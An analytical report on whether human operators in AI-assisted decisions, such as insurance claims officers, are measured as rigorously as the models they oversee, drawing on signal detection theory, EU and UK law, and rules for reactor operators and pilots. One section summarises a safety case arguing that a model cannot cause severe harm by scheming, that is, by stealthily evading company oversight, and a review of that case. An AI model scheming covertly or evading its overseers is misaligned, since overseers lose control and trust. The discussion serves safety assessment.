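# Governing human operators alongside AI models in human-AI decision systems

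## The proposal to govern the person as well as the model

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to watch, approve, correct or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Many organisations now make decisions this way. Companies and regulators have developed fairly elaborate ways of testing the model. A more recent proposal is that they should treat the person the same way, by setting a standard of performance, testing the person against it and monitoring them afterwards.

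In this report, the *operator* is the person who uses, approves, corrects or stops an AI system's outputs in a decision. The EU's AI Act uses the word differently, for providers, deployers, importers and similar parties. The *joint system* is the AI model, the operator, their interface and their working conditions, which together produce the decision.

### A claim for spoiled food

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a workflow in which seven AI agents (programs that carry out steps of a task on their own) prepare each claim. A planner agent starts the job and a cyber agent handles data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent checks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks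 for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," the company says. The agents finish their part in less than five minutes.

If the coverage agent misreads an exclusion in the policy and the audit agent repeats the mistake in its summary, the claims officer is the only remaining check. Whether she catches the error depends on how long she has, whether she opens the policy or reads only the summary, how many correct recommendations she has approved that morning, and what happens to her if she rejects too many. Allianz reports an 80 per cent cut in processing and settlement time, but gives no figure for how often its claims professionals have rejected the agents' recommendations, or how often they should have.

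An assurance file is the evidence a company keeps to show that a system is fit for use. For a system like Nemo, it would probably contain test results for the agents and, for the officer, a statement that she has the final say. The NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance commissioners, is drafting questions with roughly the same balance in its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, an optional questionnaire for examiners. In the narrative exhibit on a company's AI programme, the NAIC asks what validation and testing the company did on its own and vendors' systems, how often, with what scope and method, and whether somebody independent of the developers did it. About the person, it asks "whether there is a human in the loop". It also asks how the company finds and resolves errors, which is more relevant to how well the person does the job. The text may still be revised.

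Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, told the same regulators in August 2026 that "a human is in the loop" is the most consistent answer he hears when he asks insurers about governance. Most of those answers come in conversation, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting them, so this is one analyst's impression. He wanted companies to also be able to show a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process. Such a case would prove that the officer can say no, but not how many errors she lets through.

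### Hardoon's argument

David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, argues bluntly for testing the officer in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, an essay for Computer Weekly (Hardoon, 2026). He writes that nearly every framework treats AI agents as the main source of risk and requires that people be able to observe, control, audit and constrain them. These frameworks rely on the human as a backstop and assume that the backstop works.

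He gives three reasons for this. Law, professional norms and corporate hierarchies have governed human decisions for centuries, so regulators turn their limited attention to AI. People also place themselves at the moral centre and think of AI as a tool, so a system feels ethically sound to them as long as someone is ultimately accountable. Finally, the arrangement is convenient because it supplies a named person to blame and lets one supervisor nominally oversee dozens of agents.

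He bases his central claim on control engineering, where a controller is anything that reads the state of a process and acts to keep it on course, such as a thermostat. He argues that humans and AI systems are both fallible controllers inside the same feedback loops, and that safety is therefore a property of the loop. It depends on the loop's observability, controllability, stability, robustness and performance, whether the controller is a human or an AI. His example is a call centre. Companies demand full transcripts, real-time drift detection and kill switches for AI voice agents, but judge the human staff who take the same calls by periodic sampling and a supervisor's opinion. When the AI escalates too many calls and the staff tire, managers dismiss the result as an operational hiccup.

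From this Hardoon derives what he calls "entity agnostic" governance: judging every decision-maker, human or AI, by the same measurable properties of the control loop. For people this would mean

- telemetry (automatic records of what they do) and quantitative risk scores on existing human processes;
- real-time fatigue monitoring, which he compares to cars that detect a drowsy driver and recommend a break;
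- bias audits and limits on what a person may decide alone;
- liability and insurance rules that price human risk and AI risk symmetrically.

This opinion essay offers no data. Hardoon gives no error rates for operators, reports no trials of the measures he recommends, and supports the call-centre contrast only with his own assertion. He also lists five properties of a loop without saying how anyone would measure them in a claims officer. Engineers call a system observable when they can work out its internal state from its outputs, but it is far from obvious what that state would be for a claims officer. He expects employees and unions to resist, and admits that the audits and limits will feel dehumanising to some, but he treats this mostly as a political obstacle. The asymmetry he points to could still be real and harmful even if none of his remedies is the right one.

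### What monitoring an operator would involve

A *monitored component* is a part of a system that has a stated performance requirement, a baseline test, continuing measurement, a threshold, and a set response when the threshold is crossed. The term is narrower than "monitoring", which can mean anything from a camera over a desk to a yearly appraisal.

For Nemo's fraud agent, the company would state what share of fraudulent claims the agent must flag and how many honest ones it may flag by mistake. It would test the agent on old claims with known outcomes before launch and keep checking samples afterwards. It would also set a minimum level of performance and decide in advance to withdraw the agent if it fell below that level. For the officer, the requirement might be that she rejects at least 80 per cent of wrong recommendations. A set of prepared cases would provide the baseline, and the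 continuing measurement would use *seeded cases*, which have a known answer and are placed in her ordinary work. The planned response to poor performance could be retraining, but it could equally be a shorter shift or a redesigned screen. A training certificate and an annual appraisal would not meet these requirements, because neither sets a figure below which her performance is unacceptable.

The requirement needs two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to the problem, a body of mathematics for judging how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the operator catches. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines them:

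d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula is based on a model in which each case gives the operator some degree of suspicion, higher on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, and she rejects an output when her suspicion exceeds her personal cut-off. In this model, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it does not depend on where she puts the cut-off.

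The figures below are invented. Four officers each review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Officer | Wrong ones rejected (of 100) | Correct ones rejected (of 900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 890 |
| B | 80 | 360 | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 620 |
| C | 50 | 18 | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 932 |
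| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 900 |

Officer D approves everything and is right 900 times, more often than A. A company that scored its officers on overall accuracy would therefore rank D above both A and B, who each catch 80 of the 100 errors. To catch as many errors as A, B rejects 40 per cent of the correct recommendations. A and C are almost equally able to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, but C must be more suspicious before she rejects one. Retraining her to spot errors would probably not change that cut-off, which may come from her instructions or incentives. A catches 30 more errors than C but wrongly rejects 72 more correct recommendations, so A is the better officer only if a missed error costs the company more than 2.4 times as much as a needless rejection.

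In live work nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so testers seed cases whose correct answers they already know. Small samples also make detection rates imprecise. An officer who catches 8 of 10 wrong outputs has the same detection rate as one who catches 80 of 100, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 49 to 94 per cent for the first officer and about 71 to 87 per cent for the second. Where errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough cases to score one person fairly.

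### A person, a team or an arrangement

A company can use the record that an officer approved a particular seeded case in three ways. It can keep the record under her name and retrain, reassign or discipline her. It can combine the whole team's results and change staffing. Or it can monitor the working arrangement by leaving out names, examining how detection varies with the length of the queue, the time per claim and the layout of the summary, and then changing those conditions.

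Pooling results across a team can hide an officer who misses every error. If nine officers each catch 80 per cent of errors and a tenth catches none, the team's detection rate on equal caseloads is 72 per cent. That passes a threshold of 70, even though customers whose claims reach the tenth officer have no check on errors. Scoring each officer by name avoids this problem, but it attributes the effects of the queue and the screen to the officer.

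How much of an operator's performance is really hers? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power. She can make a real difference to the outcome. A stop button that does not work, or a rejection that everyone downstream ignores by default, is a "pseudo-option".
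- Epistemic access. She knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and what would avert it.
- Self-control. She can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe sleep deprivation can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may have a conflicting aim when she also has to watch for unfairness.

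On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This matters for scoring officers by name, because an officer who had a few seconds per claim and no way to open the policy lacked epistemic access. She was therefore not morally responsible for the error she passed, even though her name is on the payment.

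Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Six are individual: training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and *automation bias*, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or to miss what it fails to flag. The other ten belong to the technical design or the working environment, and include intervention options, job design and time pressure. The list is illustrative, and the number of factors in each group doesn't indicate their relative weight. Some of the individual factors, most clearly exhaustion, also depend on how an employer organises the work. Sterz and colleagues count accountability as both a help and a hindrance, since it can make a person more attentive but can also lead her to approve an output she doubts because overriding it means filing a report. They set no numerical thresholds for their four conditions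 and leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, since different settings need different amounts. Anyone who wants to treat the person as a monitored component therefore still has to supply the requirement.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, its users and their organisation. The oversight layer monitors the task layer and intervenes in it, and has its own task, technology, personnel and organisation. In the paper's example, radiologists who use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans are in the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors the AI for drift are in the oversight layer. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who overrides a wrong output is both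 a user and an overseer. Nemo's claims officer also has both roles.

The oversight layer divides into real-time oversight of single outputs, "systemic" oversight of patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual duties. Systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues define it, may change the attributes of the task, the humans or the organisation as well as retrain the model, so it already includes monitoring and adjusting the operator. They also supply a template for documenting the overseers' competence, authority, responsibilities and intentions. When they tried it on a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They found this without measuring anyone, but a written description of someone's competence is much weaker evidence than a test of it.

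Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy, governance and review after the fact, which detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. A human inspector's quality check on a factory line can count as either, depending on whether management treats the inspector as part of the system. If the check is part of control, they argue, the evaluation has to cover the line and the check together.

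### Three positions

Hardoon argues that the same measures should apply to human operators and AI models. A wrongly refused customer is equally badly off whether an AI agent or a human officer made the mistake, and a company that tests only one of them knows only part of its error rate. On a strong reading, humans and AI face identical metrics and thresholds. On a milder reading, both need the same five elements, but the content can differ, so that a model gets a drift detector and a person gets a limit on consecutive hours. His phrase "same measurable properties" suggests the stronger reading, but his examples mostly fit the milder one.

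Others would govern the arrangement rather than the individual. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides. It wants oversight structured around the system's limits and the way people interact with its outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives developers the duty to build in deliberate points of friction and interfaces that help the overseer keep or regain track of what an agent is doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the condition of fitting intentions and concludes that job design is an overlooked part of the problem, because overseers have to stay willing and attentive. Manheim and Homewood quote with approval the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who write that "humans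 aren't a regulatory or design patch" for badly structured systems. This approach is attractive because it gives responsibility to whoever can change the conditions. But the officer who approves everything remains a problem, and somebody still has to measure what people do, with or without their names attached, to find out whether the redesigned arrangement catches more errors.

A third view, which Hardoon describes in order to reject, is that people are already governed and are not components. On this view, law, professional norms, hierarchy and social accountability are mature systems, and human beings have a dignity that tools lack. The view combines two claims. The first is that the existing institutions are enough. This is a factual claim that may be wrong, because a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing usually follows a harm that someone noticed, and the claims officer's missed errors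 may never come to light. The second is that treating a person as a part with a failure rate misdescribes or wrongs her, because she can give reasons, refuse an instruction and answer for what she did. Someone could accept the second claim and still think the existing institutions fall short, but any remedy would then have to be one that a professional could accept as addressed to her.

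## What laws, standards and safety cases ask of each side

Hardoon complains that nearly every framework concentrates on the AI and simply trusts the human. Anyone can check this against the rulebooks. If he is right, they should contain many duties about the model and almost none about the person.

Legislators require companies to appoint human operators, train them and give them the power to overrule the system. But very few laws require anyone to find out how often those operators catch errors.

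The EU's AI Act is the most detailed AI law covered here. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that score loan applicants or rank job candidates. It splits these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Nobody has enforced these duties yet, so any account of what they require is an interpretation of the Act's text.

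For comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act covers content moderation on online platforms, and UK data protection law covers automated decisions about people. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance for any organisation. The US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots regulate the person at the controls, though they are not about AI.

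| Text | Required for the AI system | Required for the operator | Must anyone measure the operator's performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nothing | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can effectively oversee | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, with declared levels and metrics | Nothing | No |
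| AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring by the deployer, logs, suspension if a risk appears | Competence, training, authority and support | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Nothing | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 15 and 42 | Published accuracy indicators and possible error rate | Published account of training; for the largest platforms also staff numbers and qualifications | No |
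| UK data protection law | Safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated | "Meaningful" involvement, if the decision is to count as more than automated | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Measured performance, monitoring in production | Defined, assessed and documented processes for proficiency and oversight | Not necessarily |
| US reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59 | Not applicable | Minimum shifts, supervised return after a lapse, annual operating test | Yes, once a year |
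| US airline pilots, 14 CFR 121.439 | Not applicable | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | No, this rule counts practice |

### The AI Act

For the model, the Act relies heavily on disclosure. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the system's instructions for use. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also obliges the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

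A matching rule for operators wouldn't need the legislator to set a figure either. It could require the provider to test the system with typical users, mix in some wrong outputs, and declare the users' detection and false-alarm rates. None of the five articles in the table requires this.

The EU AI Act treats people as a possible source of error. Article 15(4) (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The remedy is to make the system more resilient, with the support of technical and organisational measures. A company could count a change in staffing or workload as an organisational measure, but the paragraph does not require it to check whether people make fewer mistakes afterwards. Under *Recital 155* (European Commission text), which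 is explanatory and not binding, monitoring after sale should include, where relevant, the system's interaction with other AI systems, devices and software. The recital does not mention interaction with the people who use the system.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It could use that template to ask providers for override rates or the results of tests with seeded errors.

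Oversight itself is the subject of the European Commission's text of *Article 14*. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. It must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate,

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
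- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it through a stop button or something similar.

This list covers what the overseer must be *able* to do. The item on automation bias requires even less, because a provider could plausibly satisfy it with a warning in the manual, and a warning may not achieve much. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts showed the bias too and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

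The article can also be read more strictly. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and the aim of that oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that had never watched anyone use its product would struggle to prove it meets this requirement, so a demanding authority might insist on user tests. Those tests would be a real improvement, but they would cover only the design, with a sample of people, before sale. They would provide little evidence of how well a loan officer oversees the system after using it for two years, with forty files left to review that afternoon.

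The Act requires a second human check in one case, when a deployer uses AI to identify people remotely from their biometrics, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The second check adds less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of false matches will together miss 4 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 20 per cent if the same lookalikes fool them both. The Act does not require the deployer to find out how much its checkers' errors overlap.

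The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, though deployers remain free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

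Suppose a bank uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants. If the bank learns that the model has drifted and now presents a risk under the EU AI Act, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. If a loan officer has approved every recommendation for a month, the bank has no comparable duty that directly addresses her conduct. A regulator might argue that she lacks the necessary competence, or that the bank's way of using the system has become a risk, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. The logs may well contain the evidence if they record her approvals and rejections, but Article 26 doesn't require the bank to check them for that purpose. A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law also counts as having met the basic monitoring duty.

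Overseers' competence can also fade. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they are competent to work when the automated part is unavailable. The bank's only evidence of competence could therefore be a certificate from the year it installed the system, for as long as it uses that system.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only place where the legislator directly answered the question of individual ability. The earlier version required providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The amended version requires them only to take measures to support its development, and adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify the change by citing stakeholders' reports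 that a strict duty would not suit every company and data pointing to an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms.

Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. Article 4 applies to AI systems in general, including office chatbots, and examining everyone who uses one would be odd. But the Omnibus does show that the legislator leaned towards relaxing a duty about individual ability when it looked expensive.

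### Standards, guidance and the word "meaningful"

European technical standards could make some of this more precise. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, so a standard on human oversight could in practice settle what "effectively" means. These standards are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the Omnibus, and the amended Act again requires the Commission to request them without undue delay. Until a standard defines a test of oversight, each provider has to decide for itself what evidence is enough.

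NIST's voluntary framework comes closer to recommending measurement. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for operator proficiency and, in a separate item, their processes for human oversight. An organisation could meet the proficiency item by testing operators on cases with known errors. Because the item concerns the process, the organisation could also meet it by checking that everyone attended the training course. The framework is more direct about the AI system, recommending that organisations measure its performance in conditions similar to those of deployment and monitor its behaviour in production.

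Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards for the people they affect. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not. A company would presumably have trouble calling a reviewer's involvement meaningful if she had agreed with the machine ten thousand times in a row, but the Act contains no detection test and sets no threshold for how many consecutive agreements are too many.

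The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) makes the most explicit proposals for measuring operators, though it has no legal force and states that it offers no legal interpretation. It goes well beyond the AI Act by calling for regular external audits of the people as well as the technology. Auditors would examine how far operators depend on the system's outputs, whether they see the output before or after forming their own view, whether the interface gives them enough time and information, and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement.

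Its example of the first item is VioGén, the system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS writes that this high agreement may reflect justified trust, but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is.

An agreement rate of 95 per cent is compatible with almost any level of skill. If a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an officer who catches every error and never rejects a correct output agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. If the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, an officer who catches half of the errors and rejects nothing else has the same agreement rate. An officer who rejects one recommendation in twenty at random also has that rate, on average. An auditor who has only the agreement rate cannot tell these three officers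 apart.

Two other suggestions would help more. Where time allows, operators could record their own judgement before they see the system's output, which would show how often the output changes their minds. Organisations could also put simulated anomalies into the workflow, as airports do when they project fictional threats onto X-ray images of luggage. These anomalies are seeded cases, so they can yield a detection rate. The EDPS presents them mainly as a way to keep operators alert, and mentions data on operators' readiness as a further benefit.

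It also draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", in which institutions earn trust by planning for error and self-interest. Organisations would rotate people out of oversight roles, involve several people in oversight decisions, and share the results of empirical tests of that oversight. An insurer, for example, would have to publish test results for its claims officers as well as its model, which none of the AI laws in the table requires.

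### Content moderation

The asymmetry is easiest to see in the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish regular transparency reports covering both automated and human content moderation. Platforms must give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use. For human moderators, they must describe the training and assistance they provide. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people moderate in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and language skills. These platforms must break down accuracy figures by language too, but only for the automated tools.

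A reader of these reports might learn the error rate of a platform's hate-speech classifier in Polish and how many qualified Polish speakers review posts, but not how often those reviewers are wrong. The Act nevertheless relies on people to correct automated errors. A platform may not settle a user's complaint about a decision by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise.

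Platforms report how many decisions they reverse after complaints, and some of those decisions will have been made by humans. These figures are weak evidence of how often moderators make mistakes, because they leave out every mistake that nobody contested, and the people who handle complaints may make the same mistakes as the people who made the original decisions. A platform could estimate its moderators' error rate the same way it estimates its classifier's, by having experts re-examine a random sample of decisions, but the law requires only the classifier's error rate.

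### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Other fields have regulated human operators for decades. Gan and Gan summarize the US rules for licensed nuclear reactor operators. To keep active status, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift functions under supervision before resuming. Every licence holder must pass an operating test each year, and requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed. Under the equivalent rule for airline pilots, a pilot may not serve without having made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

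Most of these requirements count hours or repetitions of practice, not how well the operator performed. An operator who works seven 8-hour shifts in three months, or 56 hours, satisfies the rule regardless of performance. Counting practice is sensible because it is easy to record and seems to predict skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that, among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flight practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total flight experience did. As Gan and Gan note, the studies linking practice to skill are observational, so they don't establish how much skill an extra landing would add.

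A regulator can also measure the wrong kind of practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, noted an increase in manual flying errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency could not ensure that pilots who had learned to work with automation kept up their manual flying, or readily determine how often they flew by hand. Takeoffs and landings were recorded under an existing rule, but manual flying skill went largely unmeasured.

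The reactor operators' annual test is different because it measures performance. These operators have a stated requirement, a yearly test with a pass mark, and a set response to a lapse in practice, so they come close to having all five elements of a monitored component. The weak element is continuing measurement, because an operator knows when she is being examined, and a good result on test day is limited evidence of how she performs in the third hour of a quiet night shift.

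The minimum number of shifts required of reactor operators would exclude almost nobody who checks AI outputs full time. A full-time claims officer would reach 56 hours within two weeks, but her ordinary work may give her very little practice at finding errors. If the system is nearly always right, she can approve thousands of claims without meeting a serious mistake, so her hours would not show that she can find one. The annual test and the rehearsal of abnormal events would be more useful to borrow. For her, both would use prepared cases in which the system has failed in some specific way. This may not be worth the expense for a claim under 500 dollars. The expense is easier to justify for reactor operators, because they form a small licensed profession and their mistakes can be catastrophic.

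### A safety case that relies on oversight

Developers of advanced AI models have begun to write *safety cases* (also called assurance cases), which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The overseers in these cases are often the developer's own staff, and the argument can depend on how well they notice problems.

Google DeepMind published such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the case, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Google DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on the assumption that humans cannot cause severe harm under the ordinary checks a company applies to its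 employees, so an AI under comparable checks could do so only if it were exceptionally good at hiding.

Six reviewers examined this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence. They found a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, which they call "an intuitive analogy". The published case also did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or which oversight mechanisms would apply to them, so a reader cannot tell who would check what or how much they would catch.

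The reviewers also offer counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they are indirect evidence about sabotage, but they show that ordinary controls can let a single disastrous change through. Any premise about what those controls will stop has to account for that.

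The reviewers worked mainly from the published paper, with little input from Google DeepMind, and could not tell whether the case had influenced any decision to deploy the model. The company may know much more about its internal checks than it has published. But the published argument uses evaluations to support its claims about the model's abilities, while relying on an analogy for its claims about the overseers' abilities.

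### Duties to appoint and duties to measure

Hardoon's claim holds up in a narrower form. The AI Act mentions automation bias and requires competent overseers, so its drafters did not assume that people are reliable. Duties to appoint operators, train them and give them authority are common, but duties to measure how well they perform are rare. The clearest duties to measure performance come from fields such as nuclear power and airport security, where regulators were worried about operators long before they worked with modern AI models.

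The explanation is probably partly practical. An inspector can check an appointment, a course or a grant of authority from documents. To check performance, she needs seeded cases, which a company has little reason to prepare unless a rule or a customer requires them. An employer that wants to score its staff must also respect legal limits on monitoring people at work, limits that don't apply to monitoring a model.

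## Models of the joint system: what a tested AI and an untested operator leave unknown

A company that meets every duty in these laws may have measured its model's error rate but not its operators'. It then does not know how often its decisions are wrong, and simple arithmetic shows how large that uncertainty is.

### The joint error rate

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *m* be the chance that the operator passes a wrong output, which is 100 per cent minus her detection rate, and let *o* be the chance that she spoils a correct output by changing it to a wrong one. A final decision can then be wrong in two ways. Either the AI makes a mistake and she lets it through, which happens in e × m of all decisions, or the AI gets it right and she spoils it, which happens in (1 − e) × o. Adding these gives

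joint error rate = e·m + (1 − e)·o

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies an equation of this form to specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas.

The formula assumes that the operator replaces every error she catches with the right answer, which is often too optimistic. A claims officer who correctly rejects a payout of 300 dollars may still settle on the wrong sum. If she catches 180 of 200 errors but corrects only 80 per cent of those, 36 of the claims she reworked are still wrong, on top of the 20 she missed. On the other hand, *o* is usually lower than her false-alarm rate, because she may reject a correct recommendation, rework the claim and arrive at the same answer, losing only time.

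The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 decisions each.

| Case | e | m | o | Wrong with no operator | Errors that escape | Decisions she spoils | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful operator | 2% | 10% | 0% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Better model, less careful operator | 1% | 60% | 0% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Older model, careful operator who also spoils some | 2% | 10% | 1% | 200 | 20 | 98 | 118 |
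| Much better model, same operator | 0.5% | 10% | 1% | 50 | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |

A company that tested only its model would record the change from the first row to the second as a success, since the model's error rate halved. But the share of errors that the operator passes rose sixfold, so three times as many errors reach customers. Halving the model's error rate reduces the errors that reach customers only if *m* less than doubles.

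In the third row the operator causes most of the remaining errors herself, although the joint system still does better than the model alone. With the much better model it does worse, because she removes 45 errors and adds about 100. She improves on the model alone only when

o < e(1 − m) / (1 − e)

which is about 1.8 per cent for the older model and 0.45 per cent for the much better one. This counts both sorts of mistake equally. If an escaped error costs 50 times as much as a spoiled decision, she is worth having in all four rows.

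A company that knows only that *e* is 2 per cent can expect between 0 and 200 errors to get past its operators in 10,000 decisions, but it cannot tell how many correct decisions the operators will make wrong. Tests with planted errors can help estimate both numbers. In *EduPanel* (2026), an evaluation of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, though someone who disagrees with an output might not change the decision.

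### Why a better model can get a worse check

A jump in *m* from 10 to 60 per cent would be extreme, and the table is invented, so it is not evidence that such a jump happens. But there are several reasons to expect *m* to rise as *e* falls.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can review, points out that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets (the *low-prevalence effect*). Higher volume can also increase harm, even if reviewers stay just as attentive. In one of the paper's examples, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications reaching a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5.

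The operator may also misjudge the model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort to spend on each project. More effort makes a project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If she judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI raises total output, because she takes on more projects and cuts her effort on each by about the right amount. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range of capability total output falls as the AI improves. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. Qi and Wang conclude that a firm may gain more from managing how people work with the AI than from buying a larger model. A company could start by asking its operators how often they think the model is wrong and comparing their answers with the measured error rate.

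Accurate beliefs are not enough to keep a worker checking the AI's output if her employer pays for results. A worker rewarded for each correct final output gains from checking only when the AI was wrong, so the better the AI, the less she gains. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the pay needed to keep her checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate, e, approaches zero. If the reward for each correct output is fixed, the pay grows at least in proportion to 1/e.

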